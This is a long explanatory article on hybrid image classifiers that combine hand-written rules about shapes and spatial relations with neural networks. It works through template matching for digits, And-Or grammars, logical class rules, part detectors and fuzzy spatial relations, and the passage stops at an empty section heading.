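# Image classifiers that combine hand-written rules about shapes and relations with neural networks

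## What a rule-and-network classifier is and why people build one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "50 km/h speed limit". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A smaller family, called neurosymbolic or hybrid classifiers, combines a network with a structure that people wrote and can read, such as a list of the shapes that make up an object and their relative positions. People build them mainly so that they can explain a decision in the terms of that structure ("there is a 5 to the left of a 0 inside a red ring") and correct the decision when one of those terms is wrong. Some also hope to need fewer training pictures.

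A neural network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and classifies it by doing arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number, its activation. The last layer produces one score per class, and the program returns the class with the highest score. A training algorithm sets the weights by going through labelled pictures and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. *xAI-CV*, a survey of explainable computer vision (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), calls this the dominant approach to image analysis.

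Training a neural network does not produce a description of what each neuron does. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, whose engineers know what the wings and wheels are for because they put them there. A network's neurons acquire their roles together, through optimisation. Researchers can try to name them afterwards. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a name for a neuron, an image generator draws five pictures of the thing named, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the name's score. These steps are then repeated. One neuron was first labelled "pool table", but a few rounds later it responded more strongly to weightlifting. A name found this way is a hypothesis, and the next round may produce a better one.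 Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single name can describe them.

The most familiar kind of explanation, a heatmap or saliency map, doesn't name the features a network used. It colours each region of the picture by how much it mattered to the winning score. The oldest method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, so the map is bright wherever a small change in the pixel would change the score a lot. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the limits of heatmaps with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marks the bird's head, chiefly the black eye and a red stripe, but the viewer has to guess whether the stripe's colour, its shape or the relative position of the parts mattered. The maps for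 other birds also almost always pointed to the head or upper body. Achtibat and colleagues then used their own method to separate the contributions of different groups of neurons, and the dotted texture of the plumage came out as the most relevant feature for this picture. Researchers can therefore recover some of the features that a trained network uses, but the labels "dots" and "red spot" were Achtibat and colleagues' own interpretation of sample patches.

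A heatmap also doesn't show which comparison it explains. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a bright patch over fur, which may explain the answer "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" without explaining "dog" rather than "cat".

### A traffic sign written as a tree

A 50 km/h sign has a red ring around a white disc, with a 5 to the left of a 0 on the disc. A heatmap with a bright patch over each digit could look much the same if the sign read 05, whereas a written description can state the order of the digits. *Knowledge-guided Semantic Computing Network* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this sign to illustrate the hybrid named in its title, and the sign is also a convenient example for defining terms.

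A *primitive* is a basic visual unit that the description names directly, such as a line, an arc or the colour red. The 5 is not a primitive here, since it breaks down further into lines and an arc. *Concept* is the wider word, for any named visual property a rule can mention, from "red" to "fuzzy body hair". A *spatial relation* is a statement about how two parts lie relative to each other: "left of", "inside", "crossing". A *rule* is a logical statement of which concepts and relations must be present or absent for a class. With ∧ for "and", a rule for the sign might run

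$$\text{sign50} \leftarrow \text{red ring}(r) \wedge \text{white disc}(d) \wedge \text{five}(a) \wedge \text{zero}(b) \wedge \text{inside}(d,r) \wedge \text{inside}(a,d) \wedge \text{inside}(b,d) \wedge \text{left of}(a,b)$$

and one could add an absence, say that no diagonal stroke crosses the disc.

A *semantic tree* arranges the same knowledge by level. The sign is at the top, the board and the number 50 are below it, the ring and the two digits are on the next level, and the lines, arcs and colours are at the bottom. Spatial relations link parts on the same level. The trees for 30 and 80 differ from this one by only one digit, and that difference is what a person asking "why 50 and not 30?" wants to know.

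The rules can't be applied to an image until a component called the *detector* decides from the pixels whether there is, for example, an arc at a given spot. In many hybrids the detector is a neural network, so the detection of shapes is still opaque, but the detector's outputs have names, such as "arc".

"Hand-built" is a loose description of such a system, because people may write only the vocabulary, or the rules as well, or even the weights that set how much each part counts. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) sorts hybrids by which components people fix in advance and which ones training supplies. (Answer set programming is a logic language whose solver finds every set of facts consistent with the rules.) In 11 of the survey's 23 systems, people wrote the rules. Another six use programs that learn rules from examples, but with a good deal of human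 help. In one, the task is to discover that the label on a pair of handwritten digits is their sum, but the template people supply already limits the answer to a digit or a sum of two digits. In NeSyFOLD, by contrast, an algorithm extracts the rules from a trained network, and people supply only the names of the objects, through annotated pictures.

The classifier can use rules in four ways. In fusion, the program scores each class once by the rules and once by the network, then adds the scores. In a bottleneck, the program computes the class by applying the rules to the detected concepts alone. A training penalty raises the loss whenever the network's outputs break a rule. A post-hoc explanation uses the rules to describe a decision that the network made without them.

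### Readable and faithful

People call all of these arrangements "interpretable", but the word combines two claims. The first is that a person can read the structure, which is easily true of the tree for the traffic sign. The second is that the structure is *faithful*, meaning that it shows what actually produced the decision. Suppose a second-vote classifier labels a sign "50 km/h". Its tree may show the ring, disc, 5 and 0 all as expected, even though the network's vote decided the label for reasons nobody can see. The tree is still readable, but it is a wrong, or at best incomplete, account of the decision.

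*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, draws a closely related distinction between how convincing people find an explanation and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Its example of the danger is a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing rationale, and mistakes that rationale for the real basis of the prediction. Heatmaps can mislead in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adebayo and co-workers randomised networks' weights and found that many heatmap methods still produced similar maps, which could therefore hardly be showing what the networks had learned.

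Explanations are more faithful if the classifier can reach its decision only through the rules. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) say that hybrids can typically count as interpretable by design when the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meaning to each symbol. A person can then trace which symbols led to the answer and how. The trace is faithful to that symbolic step, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at "there is a 5 here".

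A correct answer does not guarantee the shared meaning either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a driving system that correctly stops for a pedestrian, but whose explanation for stopping is a red light that is not in the picture. This fault is known as a reasoning shortcut.

Rules used only as a training penalty offer less. They may well have shaped the network, but Marra and colleagues point out that keeping the symbolic part explicit is what lets people inspect its reasoning when the system runs. Penalties also allow trade-offs, so a network trained with one can still break the rule on a new picture.

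### From toy blocks to Italian portals

Recognising things by their parts and relations is a much older idea than deep learning. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), an MIT doctoral thesis, used scenes built from toy blocks. The learner received arches and near misses, which are scenes that only just fail to be an arch. It had to form an abstract description that would pick out new arches, including larger ones and ones partly hidden behind another block. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a reconstruction of the learner that starts from descriptions of the scenes. The original blocks were white with flat faces, which made finding the parts in the pixels about as easy as possible.

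In the late 1970s and early 1980s, K. S. Fu and his school tried to describe pictures with grammars, much as linguists build sentences from phrases and phrases from words. The effort faltered in the 1980s, partly because nobody had a visual vocabulary that was realistic enough for actual objects and that a program could detect reliably. Picture grammars were also difficult because the parts of a picture don't come in a line as words do, so the grammar has to state adjacency and position explicitly.

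And-Or grammars, which Song-Chun Zhu and collaborators developed later, do this with two kinds of node. An And-node breaks an object into parts that belong together, with side links for the spatial relations among them. An Or-node lists alternatives. A clock, for example, has a frame, hands and numerals; it may have two hands or three, and its numerals may be Arabic, Roman or missing. Picking one branch at every Or-node gives one particular clock, so a small vocabulary covers many clocks. The speed-limit signs also fit this scheme, with an And-node for the ring, disc and number and an Or-node for the choice of 30, 50 or 80. Shi and colleagues cite Zhu's And-Or templates as earlier work on recognizing objects from a hierarchy of parts.

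As early as 1996, De Gregorio's *Is that Portal Gothic?* described a system that combined readable rules with a neural network and could explain its results. It was designed to sort photographs of portals in old Italian buildings by the shape of the arch. A network trained on whole portals had done badly, apparently because it could not distinguish shapes that filled nearly the same area of the picture, however different their geometry. De Gregorio therefore used the network only to detect local features. Six detectors, trained in ten seconds on simple drawings, each responded to one feature, such as a top that is part of a circle, and about 30 written rules combined the features into a portal.

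The program proposed candidate shapes based on the top of the portal, then ran detectors for the corners each shape would need. In De Gregorio's worked example, the detectors found a straight top, which left three candidates, and rounded corners on both sides reduced these to one. For the vertical sides, the strongest response was on the left, but a rule about geometric coherence rejected it because its counterpart on the right was at a different height and the two were not symmetrical about the top. The next strongest response failed for a similar reason. The program chose the only pair of sides consistent with each other and with the corners, even though the left one had the lowest-ranked response, and correctly identified the portal as a polycentric arch. Selecting the strongest responses alone would not have reconstructed the portal. Because every step was a rule, the program could output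 the reasons for its choice and for rejecting each alternative.

This is a very good explanation, but the program accepted a weak detection partly because a plausible portal required that feature. The feature was there in this photograph. De Gregorio's paper gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the program would accept a feature that isn't there for the same reason.

### Where hybrids stand in 2026

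The rules have become far more expressive since then, but the pictures have advanced somewhat less than one might expect. Most of the systems in Rader and Russo's survey reach 80 to 100% on their benchmarks, which are mostly simple images such as handwritten digits and computer-drawn shapes. Hybrids that have to learn their visual symbols from the final answers alone, with no labels for the symbols themselves, have got no further than pictures 32 pixels square in ten categories. For anything harder, the builders train the detectors on labelled concepts or start from a pretrained model. NeSyFOLD, which works on photographs, scored 78% on German traffic signs and between 92% and 44% on indoor and outdoor scenes as the task got harder, slightly below the network from which it took its rules. The survey covers only hybrids built on one logic language, so it is a fairly large sample of the field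 but not a complete one.

Large general models, trained on internet-scale data, lead image recognition. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, a tutorial from April 2026, say that vision models excel at recognition but typically lack explicit relational reasoning, the gap hybrids aim to fill. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked whether it still makes sense to train a hybrid's detectors from scratch. On five benchmarks, four of them with pictures, they compared specially trained detectors with general models prompted to name the symbols. In both cases a written program did the reasoning. The trained detectors won on three benchmarks, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and the prompted models won on two, by 15 and 39. The trained detectors' lead shrank as the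 general models got larger. The general models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded, so the comparison probably understates what prompting can do now. Both approaches are hybrids, so the results don't count against hybrids themselves, but they do suggest that a hybrid's detector may increasingly be an existing general model.

Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to build a hybrid image classifier. Marra and colleagues argue for hybrids on other grounds, including efficiency, enforceable constraints and meaningful explanations, though they concede that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model enough. However, people must write the knowledge down and keep it up to date, and Oneto and colleagues list this work among the field's open problems.

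## Writing a class down as shapes and relations

Before a program can compare a picture with a written description of a class, someone must decide which shapes the description may mention, which relations count, and how closely a picture must fit. A drawing like the speed-limit tree leaves most of these choices open. Shi and colleagues settled them in their Semantic Computing Network with arithmetic simple enough to follow by hand. The design dates from 2018, and a journal version followed in 2021.

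### A dictionary and four tables

The written knowledge begins with a dictionary, which has the same levels as the semantic tree and a standard picture for every entry. Different objects can share an entry, so a car and a lorry could both use the entry for a wheel. The links between levels mean "and", so a car must have both wheels and windows.

The version that Shi and colleagues tested on handwritten digits is much flatter, with only two levels, the digit and its primitives. Each primitive is a closed loop, a line or an arc. The program finds primitives by comparing the thinned strokes with standard shapes, and it keeps the two most typical of each kind, so at most six describe a digit. For each one it stores properties such as the end points of a line or the centre of a loop.

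Four tables then record how the primitives lie relative to each other. The crossing table records whether two primitives intersect. The distance table compares the gap between two points with a threshold that people set in advance. The angle table covers the angles between primitives, and the location table covers relations such as "above" and "left of". Each entry is 1 if the image contains both primitives and the relation holds, and 0 otherwise. For digits, there are 8 crossing entries, 95 distances, 11 angles and 13 locations. Joined together, these 127 entries form the image's relation table, *R*, which leaves out everything else about the image, such as the thickness of the pen.

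### Counting a template for each class

Nobody has to write down that a 9 has its loop above its tail, because the program gets this by counting. It computes *R* for each of the *K* training images of a class and adds the tables up entry by entry, which gives the class template:

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(k)$$

If the loop is above the tail in 900 of 1,000 nines, that entry of the template is 900. To classify a new image, the program computes a match *d* with each class:

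$$d = \frac{T \cdot R}{\lVert T \rVert_1}$$

The numerator adds up the template's counts for the relations that hold in the new image, and the denominator adds up all the template's counts, so the match is a share between 0 and 1. Softmax then turns the matches into probabilities without changing their order, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

Shi and colleagues say recognition through the tree needs no training. That is true in that no algorithm adjusts weights step by step, but the templates still come from labelled images. People chose the primitives, the relations and the thresholds, and the data determined how much each relation counts for each class.

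A small made-up example shows the method at its best. A 6 and a 9 both consist of a loop and a tail, and only the position of the loop separates them. Take three entries: loop above tail, loop below tail, loop crossing tail. Suppose there are ten training images of each digit, the crossing shows up in all of them, and the program gets the position of the loop in nine out of ten. The templates are then

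$$T_9 = (9, 0, 10), \qquad T_6 = (0, 9, 10)$$

A new, well-written 9 has the table *R* = (1, 0, 1), so

$$d_9 = \frac{9 + 10}{19} = 1, \qquad d_6 = \frac{10}{19} \approx 0.53$$

A reader can see why the program answers "9" by comparing the two sums. The crossing added 10 to both, so the whole difference comes from "loop above tail".

The 6 still scored more than half because it matched a relation that all 6s and 9s share. Shared relations like this one shrink the margin between the two digits. If ten entries held for both digits instead of one, the 6 would match at 100/109, or about 0.92. The one relation that distinguishes the digits would then be worth only 0.08, and a single misplaced stroke could outweigh it.

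A worse fault is that the formula never subtracts anything. Suppose a messy image has the table (1, 1, 1), with a loop above the tail and another below it. It then matches both 9 and 6 perfectly, at 19/19. Any image that contains every relation ever counted for a class gets a match of 1, whatever else it contains. An image in which all 127 relations held would match all ten digits perfectly. No real digit looks like that, but even in ordinary images an extra relation, say from a stray stroke, can only raise a match or leave it unchanged. Classes with few relations also have an unfair advantage, because a more complicated digit may happen to contain all of them.

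A naive Bayes classifier, a standard statistical method, would compute a better score from the same counts. For each relation, it uses the counts to find the fraction of the class's examples that match the image, whether the relation is present or absent, and then multiplies these fractions. The clean 9 above scores 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 as a 9 and 0 × 0.1 × 1 = 0 as a 6. The messy image correctly scores 0 for both. In practice, one adds a small number to every count so that a single unseen relation doesn't make a class's score 0. This formula is as readable as the original.

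### Why the tree alone stops at 63%

On its own, the tree got 63% of images right, a single figure that Shi and colleagues give for both the digits and a set of German traffic signs. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right and, with 43 kinds of sign, roughly 2% of the signs, so the description clearly carries information. But handwritten digits are among the easiest tests in image recognition, and ordinary networks get nearly all of them right.

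It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the description, because the program may also have missed primitives that were there. Shi and colleagues don't break down the errors or test the tree on primitives marked by hand. Still, the design itself has some visible weaknesses.

Each class has a single template, although people write the same digit in different ways. Suppose five out of ten training 7s have a bar across the stem. With one entry for the corner at the top and one for the bar, the template is (10, 5). A barred 7 matches at 1, but a plain 7 matches at only 10/15, or 0.67, even though the bar is optional. Another digit's template may then match the plain 7 better. Pairwise relations also describe a 0 or a 1 poorly, because either may consist of a single primitive.

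For the traffic signs, the vocabulary consists of 3 outer shapes, 3 colours and 43 inner symbols, such as a bicycle or a pedestrian, which is as many symbols as there are kinds of sign. The program therefore seems to recognise mostly whole symbols, whereas the drawn tree builds the number 50 out of lines and arcs. An explanation such as "this is the bicycle sign because it has a bicycle on it" is correct but not very informative.

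The relations may also be too simple. Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Full interpretation of minimal images*, studied which relations a program needs to label every part of an object. They used tiny crops that people can only just recognise, such as a horse's muzzle or the knot of a tie. Trimming such a crop by a fifth, or blurring it slightly, makes it unrecognisable to most viewers, so nearly everything in it must matter. People named the parts, about eight per crop, and the program selected the useful relations among them from examples. Using only proximity and relative displacement, the program labelled the parts much less well than people do.

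Ben-Yosef and colleagues then took a longer list of candidate relations from research on human vision, including parallelism, containment and bisection. They added each candidate to a basic model and kept it if average precision, a measure of how well the model separates true examples from false ones, rose by at least 1%. For every crop they had 120 true examples and 8,000 images of other things. The relations that helped included whether two contours of the muzzle connect and whether two contours meet at a sharp bend. In the digit tables, 108 of the 127 entries are distances or locations, much the same kind that proved too weak in this study. This suggests that adding more distances to the digit tables would help little, though it doesn't prove that the tables are inadequate, because labelling the parts of a horse's head is harder than telling digits apart.

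Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say that real objects vary in posture, detail and background, that human descriptions are limited, and that some features are hard to put into words at all, so they add a neural network's score to the tree's. They are surely right about some features, such as the look of fur. But the bar on a 7 is easy to put into words, and the problem there is that the tree has no place for it.

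### Alternatives and absences

The Or-nodes of an And-Or graph can hold alternative versions of a class. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2006) separates alternatives with a vertical bar, so a 7 would be written "plain 7 | barred 7". Each version would have its own template, and a plain 7 would match the plain template with a score of 1.

As *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (2023) describes the clock graph, each of three rings in the frame is also optional. With two choices for the hands and three for the numerals, the alternatives multiply to 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 kinds of clock from only 11 written options. The relations are also more varied than in the digit tables. Zhu and Mumford join the hands by a hinge, make the rings concentric and arrange the numerals radially.

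As with the digit templates, people write the structure by hand, and the numbers, here the probability of each option, are learned from data. Zhu and Mumford report experiments that needed only about 20 to 50 distinct training examples per category, because the grammar can combine parts in ways the examples don't show. An author can add a new view of a car as one more option beside "front", "side" and "back", but must first notice that the view is missing.

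Logical rules can also state what must be absent. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, use rules written by experts to explain the decisions of a neural network. Each condition in these rules is a concept, the absence of a concept (¬, "not") or a choice between concepts (∨, "or"). One of their two test sets consists of computer-drawn patterns with invented names. A pattern belongs to the class Kallow if

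$$(\text{Alorn} \vee \text{Vornex}) \wedge (\text{Krad} \vee \text{Zandool}) \wedge \neg\text{Guffit} \wedge \neg\text{Smeek} \wedge \neg\text{Hebda} \wedge \neg\text{Wexil}$$

A single Guffit rules the image out, however well the rest fits. The template formula has no such penalty. A class can have several rules. Kallow's second rule requires Frib or Voop instead of Krad or Zandool, and forbids a different set of four. Two rules for one class serve the same purpose as an Or-node.

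In strict logic, a rule fails outright if the detector misses one concept, whereas a template's match score would drop only a little. A program that uses such rules on real pictures therefore needs a way to score a rule when the detections are uncertain.

These rules also contain no spatial relations. Each concept describes the whole image, so a rule can require a 5 and a 0 but can't refer to the individual digits and require the 5 to be to the left of the 0. The rule for the 50 km/h sign could do this because it had variables for individual parts. Without variables, "5 to the left of 0" has to be a separate concept with its own detector. Each of the 127 entries in the digit tables is likewise a relation turned into a single yes-or-no fact.

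The simplest form is a graph that links parts to classes. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (2021) uses one for four styles of historic building. Experts mark each of 14 architectural elements as expected or not expected in each style, and an art historian could check all 56 marks in a few minutes. The graph doesn't record where the elements are, so a façade with columns on top of its arches would be represented the same way as one with arches on top of its columns.

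### Gaps and overlaps between rules

A set of rules can have faults that no single rule has. A picture may satisfy none of them, or satisfy two that name different classes. Mirhaji and colleagues assume that neither happens, and they write the assumption as a formula:

$$\sum_{r} \mathbf{1}[C(x) \models r] = 1 \quad \text{for every image } x$$

Here *C*(*x*) is the list of concepts truly present in the image, ⊨ means "satisfies", and each term is 1 if rule *r* holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is 1 only if exactly one rule holds, so the formula combines coverage (at least one rule holds for every image) with mutual exclusivity (no two rules hold at once).

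A computer can check whether the rules are mutually exclusive without using any images. With 16 concepts there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations, and Mirhaji and colleagues checked all of them to confirm that no two of their six rules for the drawn patterns are ever true at the same time. The negations in the rules make them exclusive. For example, Kallow's first rule requires Krad or Zandool, and its second excludes both. With 127 entries there are too many combinations to list, but a logic solver could still search for a clash between two given rules.

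No such check can show whether the rules cover every image, because that depends on which combinations of concepts occur in the world. Each of the six rules requires at least one concept from each of two pairs and excludes four others, so it covers 9/256 of all combinations, and the six together cover about 21%. This doesn't matter in the experiment, because the program that drew the patterns made each one fit a rule, but real photographs may not fit any. In the second test set, three rules built from four concepts classify photographs of bees, and they cover 9 of the 16 combinations. A smooth green bee carrying no pollen fits none of the three rules, although it may simply not have visited a flower yet.

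The program then still gives an answer. It divides each rule's score by the total, so the scores always add up to 1, and one rule can score highest even if all of them fit badly. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect pictures that no rule covers. The digit templates have the same problem, since the program chooses the highest match however low it is. Refusing to answer below some minimum match would be an unreliable safeguard with the original formula, because a cluttered image can match everything well.

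The assumption that classes never overlap can also be wrong. Some scribbles could be either a 4 or a 9, and mutually exclusive rules can't represent that. Mirhaji and colleagues leave overlapping rules to future work.

### What a new class costs its author

Zhu and Mumford estimate that there are 3,000 or more object categories, many of which vary widely within the category. Their figure comes from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who opened a dictionary at random pages and counted the nouns that name objects. With so many categories, people can write the knowledge down only if each new class takes little work. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that writing it by hand is slow and does not scale, and that programs should extract it from data instead.

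The work needed to add a class depends mostly on how much of the existing vocabulary it can use. Adding the letter X to the digit classifier would be easy. An X is two crossing lines, the tables already cover lines and crossings, and the program would only have to count over some labelled examples. The letter O would be harder because hardly anything in the tables could separate it from a 0. The person writing the rules would first have to think of a new relation that does, and there may not be one.

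If the rules must exclude each other, adding a class can also mean changing existing rules. The bee rules already assign every combination that includes a fuzzy body to a class. Another fuzzy bee therefore requires a fifth concept to tell it apart, and that concept must be written into at least one rule that already worked. The new concept also needs a trained detector. Mirhaji and colleagues used roughly 900 to 1,200 labelled training pictures for each of the four existing concepts.

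Some bird classifiers take much more work than others to extend to a new species. The standard set of 200 bird species comes with a table of 312 attributes, such as the colour of the wing. According to *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024), adding a species to a classifier based on such a table means filling in all the attributes, editing the weights that link them to classes, and retraining. For a new species, the paper's own classifier needs 12 short descriptions in ordinary English, one for each part of the bird. The program finds the 12 parts in the picture, measures how well each one fits its description, and adds up the results.

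Pham and colleagues tried this with the Eastern Bluebird, which was not among the 200 species. The classifier first labeled it an Indigo Bunting, another blue bird. The researchers copied the bunting's 12 descriptions and rewrote those for the throat and wings, using a birdwatching site that mentions the bluebird's rusty or brick-red throat. The fit between the wings and their description rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and the classifier identified the bluebird correctly without retraining. Its probability for the bluebird was only 4.45%, but an even spread across 201 species would give each about 0.5%.

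The descriptions affect the decisions. When Pham and colleagues swapped them at random between species, accuracy fell from 64.33% to 0.88%. The language model GPT-4 wrote most of the descriptions, and Pham and colleagues concede that some may be inaccurate.

This method makes adding a class very easy, but it cannot express some things that the other forms can. Each description covers only one part, so an author cannot state how two parts lie relative to each other, and no condition in the sum is compulsory. The author's work is also light because the network had already trained on about 290,000 pictures of some 11,000 species. An author who types "brick-red throat" relies on that network to find the throat and recognise the colour.

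## Finding the shapes and judging how they are placed

After the detector finds the parts that a rule names, the program must determine how they are placed relative to each other. This requires defining relations such as "left of" in terms of coordinates. If either step produces an error, the program applies the rules to a false fact.

### Thinning a 6 to find its loop

Shi and colleagues wrote their detector by hand. Each handwritten digit is a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image. The program first thins the strokes to a skeleton of lines about one pixel wide. Then it searches the skeleton for closed contours, such as the loops in a neatly written 0, 6, 8 or 9. It records each contour as a circle or ellipse and erases it before looking for lines and arcs, so it can't also report the side of a loop as an arc. In a 6, only the tail is left by then. The program computes the relation tables from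 the measurements of these shapes, without using the pixels again.

Suppose the pen skipped and left a one-pixel gap in the loop of a 6, which a person would hardly notice. The skeleton no longer contains a closed contour, so the program finds no loop and searches the whole digit for lines and arcs as one long curl. Every table entry that involves a loop becomes 0. In the earlier made-up three-entry example, a clean 6 matches the template for 6 at 19/19, but this one matches at 0/19. In the full table, the arcs found in place of the loop may also switch on entries typical of a 5 or a 2.

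Thickening the strokes slightly before thinning them closes small gaps, but it also closes small openings that belong there, such as the mouth of a tightly curled 5, which then looks like a 6. Some people's gaps are wider than other people's openings, so no single amount of thickening is right for everyone.

Photographs of traffic signs are in colour and often dark, so the program first evens out the brightness and separates the colours. It then compares the picture with stored images of a triangle, a circle, a bicycle and other shapes, and records which ones match. This technique, called template matching, suits signs because every bicycle sign carries the same drawing of a bicycle, but it would not work for finding real bicycles, which vary in appearance.

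### Detectors that learn from examples

When parts vary more than printed symbols do, builders train the detector. In the most direct method, people draw a rectangle around each part in many pictures and label it, and a network learns to output labeled rectangles with scores. A program can compute relations from the rectangles' positions, but drawing the training rectangles takes a lot of work.

Small predictors on a shared backbone need less computation and labelling. The picture goes through a large pretrained network once, and each concept has its own short list of weights that turns the network's internal features into a score. Only these weights need training, and people only have to mark whether the concept is present. But each predictor usually outputs one score for the whole picture, so the scores for "spout" and "handle" don't show which is on the left.

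Some newer models need no training for the concept. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, take a typed word and return rectangles around whatever matches it. *Explainable and Resource-Efficient Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs for Decision-Critical Applications* (2026) passes YOLO-World's rectangles directly to a module that computes relations geometrically. Promptable segmenters, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), trace an object's outline instead of drawing a box.

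These models are better at whole objects than at parts. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) presents a collection of pictures with labelled outlines for 3,308 kinds of part and compares those labels with what such models produce. An open-vocabulary model trained on several other part collections misnamed the parts of objects that were new to it. SAM traced some parts well but did poorly where the edge of a part was faint, as on a camel, and it does not name the parts it outlines. Ordinary training on the labelled parts worked well. A classifier whose rules mention parts such as spouts and handles may therefore still need people to label those parts.

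### From two positions to "right of"

Once the program has two rectangles, the simplest way to find the relation between them is to compare their centres. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) does this with rectangles from Grounding DINO. If the centres are further apart horizontally than vertically, the relation is "left" or "right". Otherwise, it is "above" or "below".

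This is a crisp relation, either true or false, with a cut-off at 45 degrees. Suppose part B is 100 pixels to the right of part A and 97 pixels higher. The line from A to B rises at an angle θ of about 44 degrees, so B counts as "right of" A. If B moves up another seven pixels, the angle is 46 degrees, B counts as "above" A, and any rule that requires "right of" fails. A person would describe both pictures the same way, as "up and to the right".

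A fuzzy relation has a degree between 0 and 1 instead. One simple choice is

$$\mu_{\text{right}}(\theta) = \cos^2\theta \quad \text{for } |\theta| < 90^\circ, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

At 44 degrees this gives 0.52 and at 46 degrees 0.48, so a small movement changes the value only slightly. The value measures how well the words "right of" fit B's position. It is not a probability, because B's position is known exactly in this example. A detector's score of 0.52 for "spout", by contrast, reflects uncertainty about whether there is a spout at all.

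Adding a confidence value to a crisp relation doesn't remove the jump. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* uses its geometric relation to check another model's answer. The confidence is 0.2 if the two disagree, and if they agree it rises from 0.5 to 1 as the objects get further apart. If the other model answers "right" in the example above, the confidence is 1 at 44 degrees and 0.2 at 46, before a correction for the quality of the detections.

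Centres also ignore shape, which matters for large or bent objects. Pierrard, Poli and Hudelot (2019), in *A New Approach for Explainable Multiple Organ Annotation with Few Data*, use whole outlines to label organs in medical scans. To judge whether organ B is to the left of organ A, their program first gives every pixel of the scan a degree of being left of A. One can picture a lamp at every point of A, shining to the left and fading towards the sides, with each pixel taking the brightest light that reaches it. The resulting map is called a fuzzy landscape, written μ_A below. The program then measures how far B lies in the light:

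$$\mu(A,B) = \frac{\sum_x \min\big(\mu_A(x), \mu_B(x)\big)}{\min\big(\sum_x \mu_A(x),\ \sum_x \mu_B(x)\big)}$$

Here μ_B(*x*) is 1 for pixels inside B and 0 elsewhere. The result is the average brightness over B, unless B is larger than the lit area. If B had four pixels, with degrees 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, it would be left of A to degree 0.75.

An expert chooses the vocabulary, which consists of four directions plus "close to", "symmetrical to" and "stretched". With nine organs, that makes 441 values for each scan. From the training scans, the program keeps the relations that hold often and strongly enough for each organ, with thresholds ranging from 0.80 for the bladder to 0.98 for the right lung. To label a new scan, it searches for the assignment of the nine names to the nine regions that best satisfies these relations, using each name once. It can also output an explanation, such as that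 a region is "very likely" the left lung because it is to the left of the right lung, symmetrical to it and above the spleen. The relation that fits least well determines the strength of the wording, here "very likely".

On 35 scans, the program labelled every organ correctly using only the directions, and it got at least 99% right after training on two scans. But the dataset supplied the outlines of the organs, so the program did not have to detect them, and every scan contained all nine organs in the arrangement that human bodies share. The experiment therefore shows that fuzzy relations can be very informative when detection is perfect. *Spatial Relation Learning for Explainable Image Classification and Annotation in Critical Applications* (Pierrard, Poli and Hudelot, 2020) extends the method from labelling regions to classifying whole images, again starting from regions that are already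 outlined. The earlier *Fuzzy Spatial Relation Ontology for Image Interpretation* (Hudelot, Atif and Bloch, 2008) organised such relations into a formal vocabulary and used it to recognise structures in brain scans.

### Inside, touching and overlapping

A program can define relations that don't involve direction, such as "inside", by checking which parts of two regions meet. The standard nine-intersection model divides each region into an interior, a boundary and an exterior, which gives nine pairs of parts to check. If the boundaries meet but the interiors don't, the regions touch. If the interiors meet and no part of A reaches the exterior of B, then A is inside B. If the interiors meet and each region extends outside the other, they overlap.

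Such a scheme is called a qualitative calculus because a program can also derive new relations from known ones. If the 5 is inside the white disc, and the disc doesn't meet a certain patch of sky, the 5 can't meet that patch. If the detector finds that the 5 does meet the patch, at least one of the three detections is wrong.

Because the definitions are exact, the way a shape is outlined can change whether a rule holds. The rule for the 50 km/h sign requires the disc to be inside the red ring. If the detector returns only the red pixels, the disc lies in the hole, which counts as part of the ring's exterior, so the disc only touches the ring and the rule fails on every sign. The program has to fill in the ring's outline first. An outline drawn one pixel too small can also separate two parts that are in contact, so that they no longer count as "touching", but such an error usually doesn't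 affect "inside".

### The teapot and the vase

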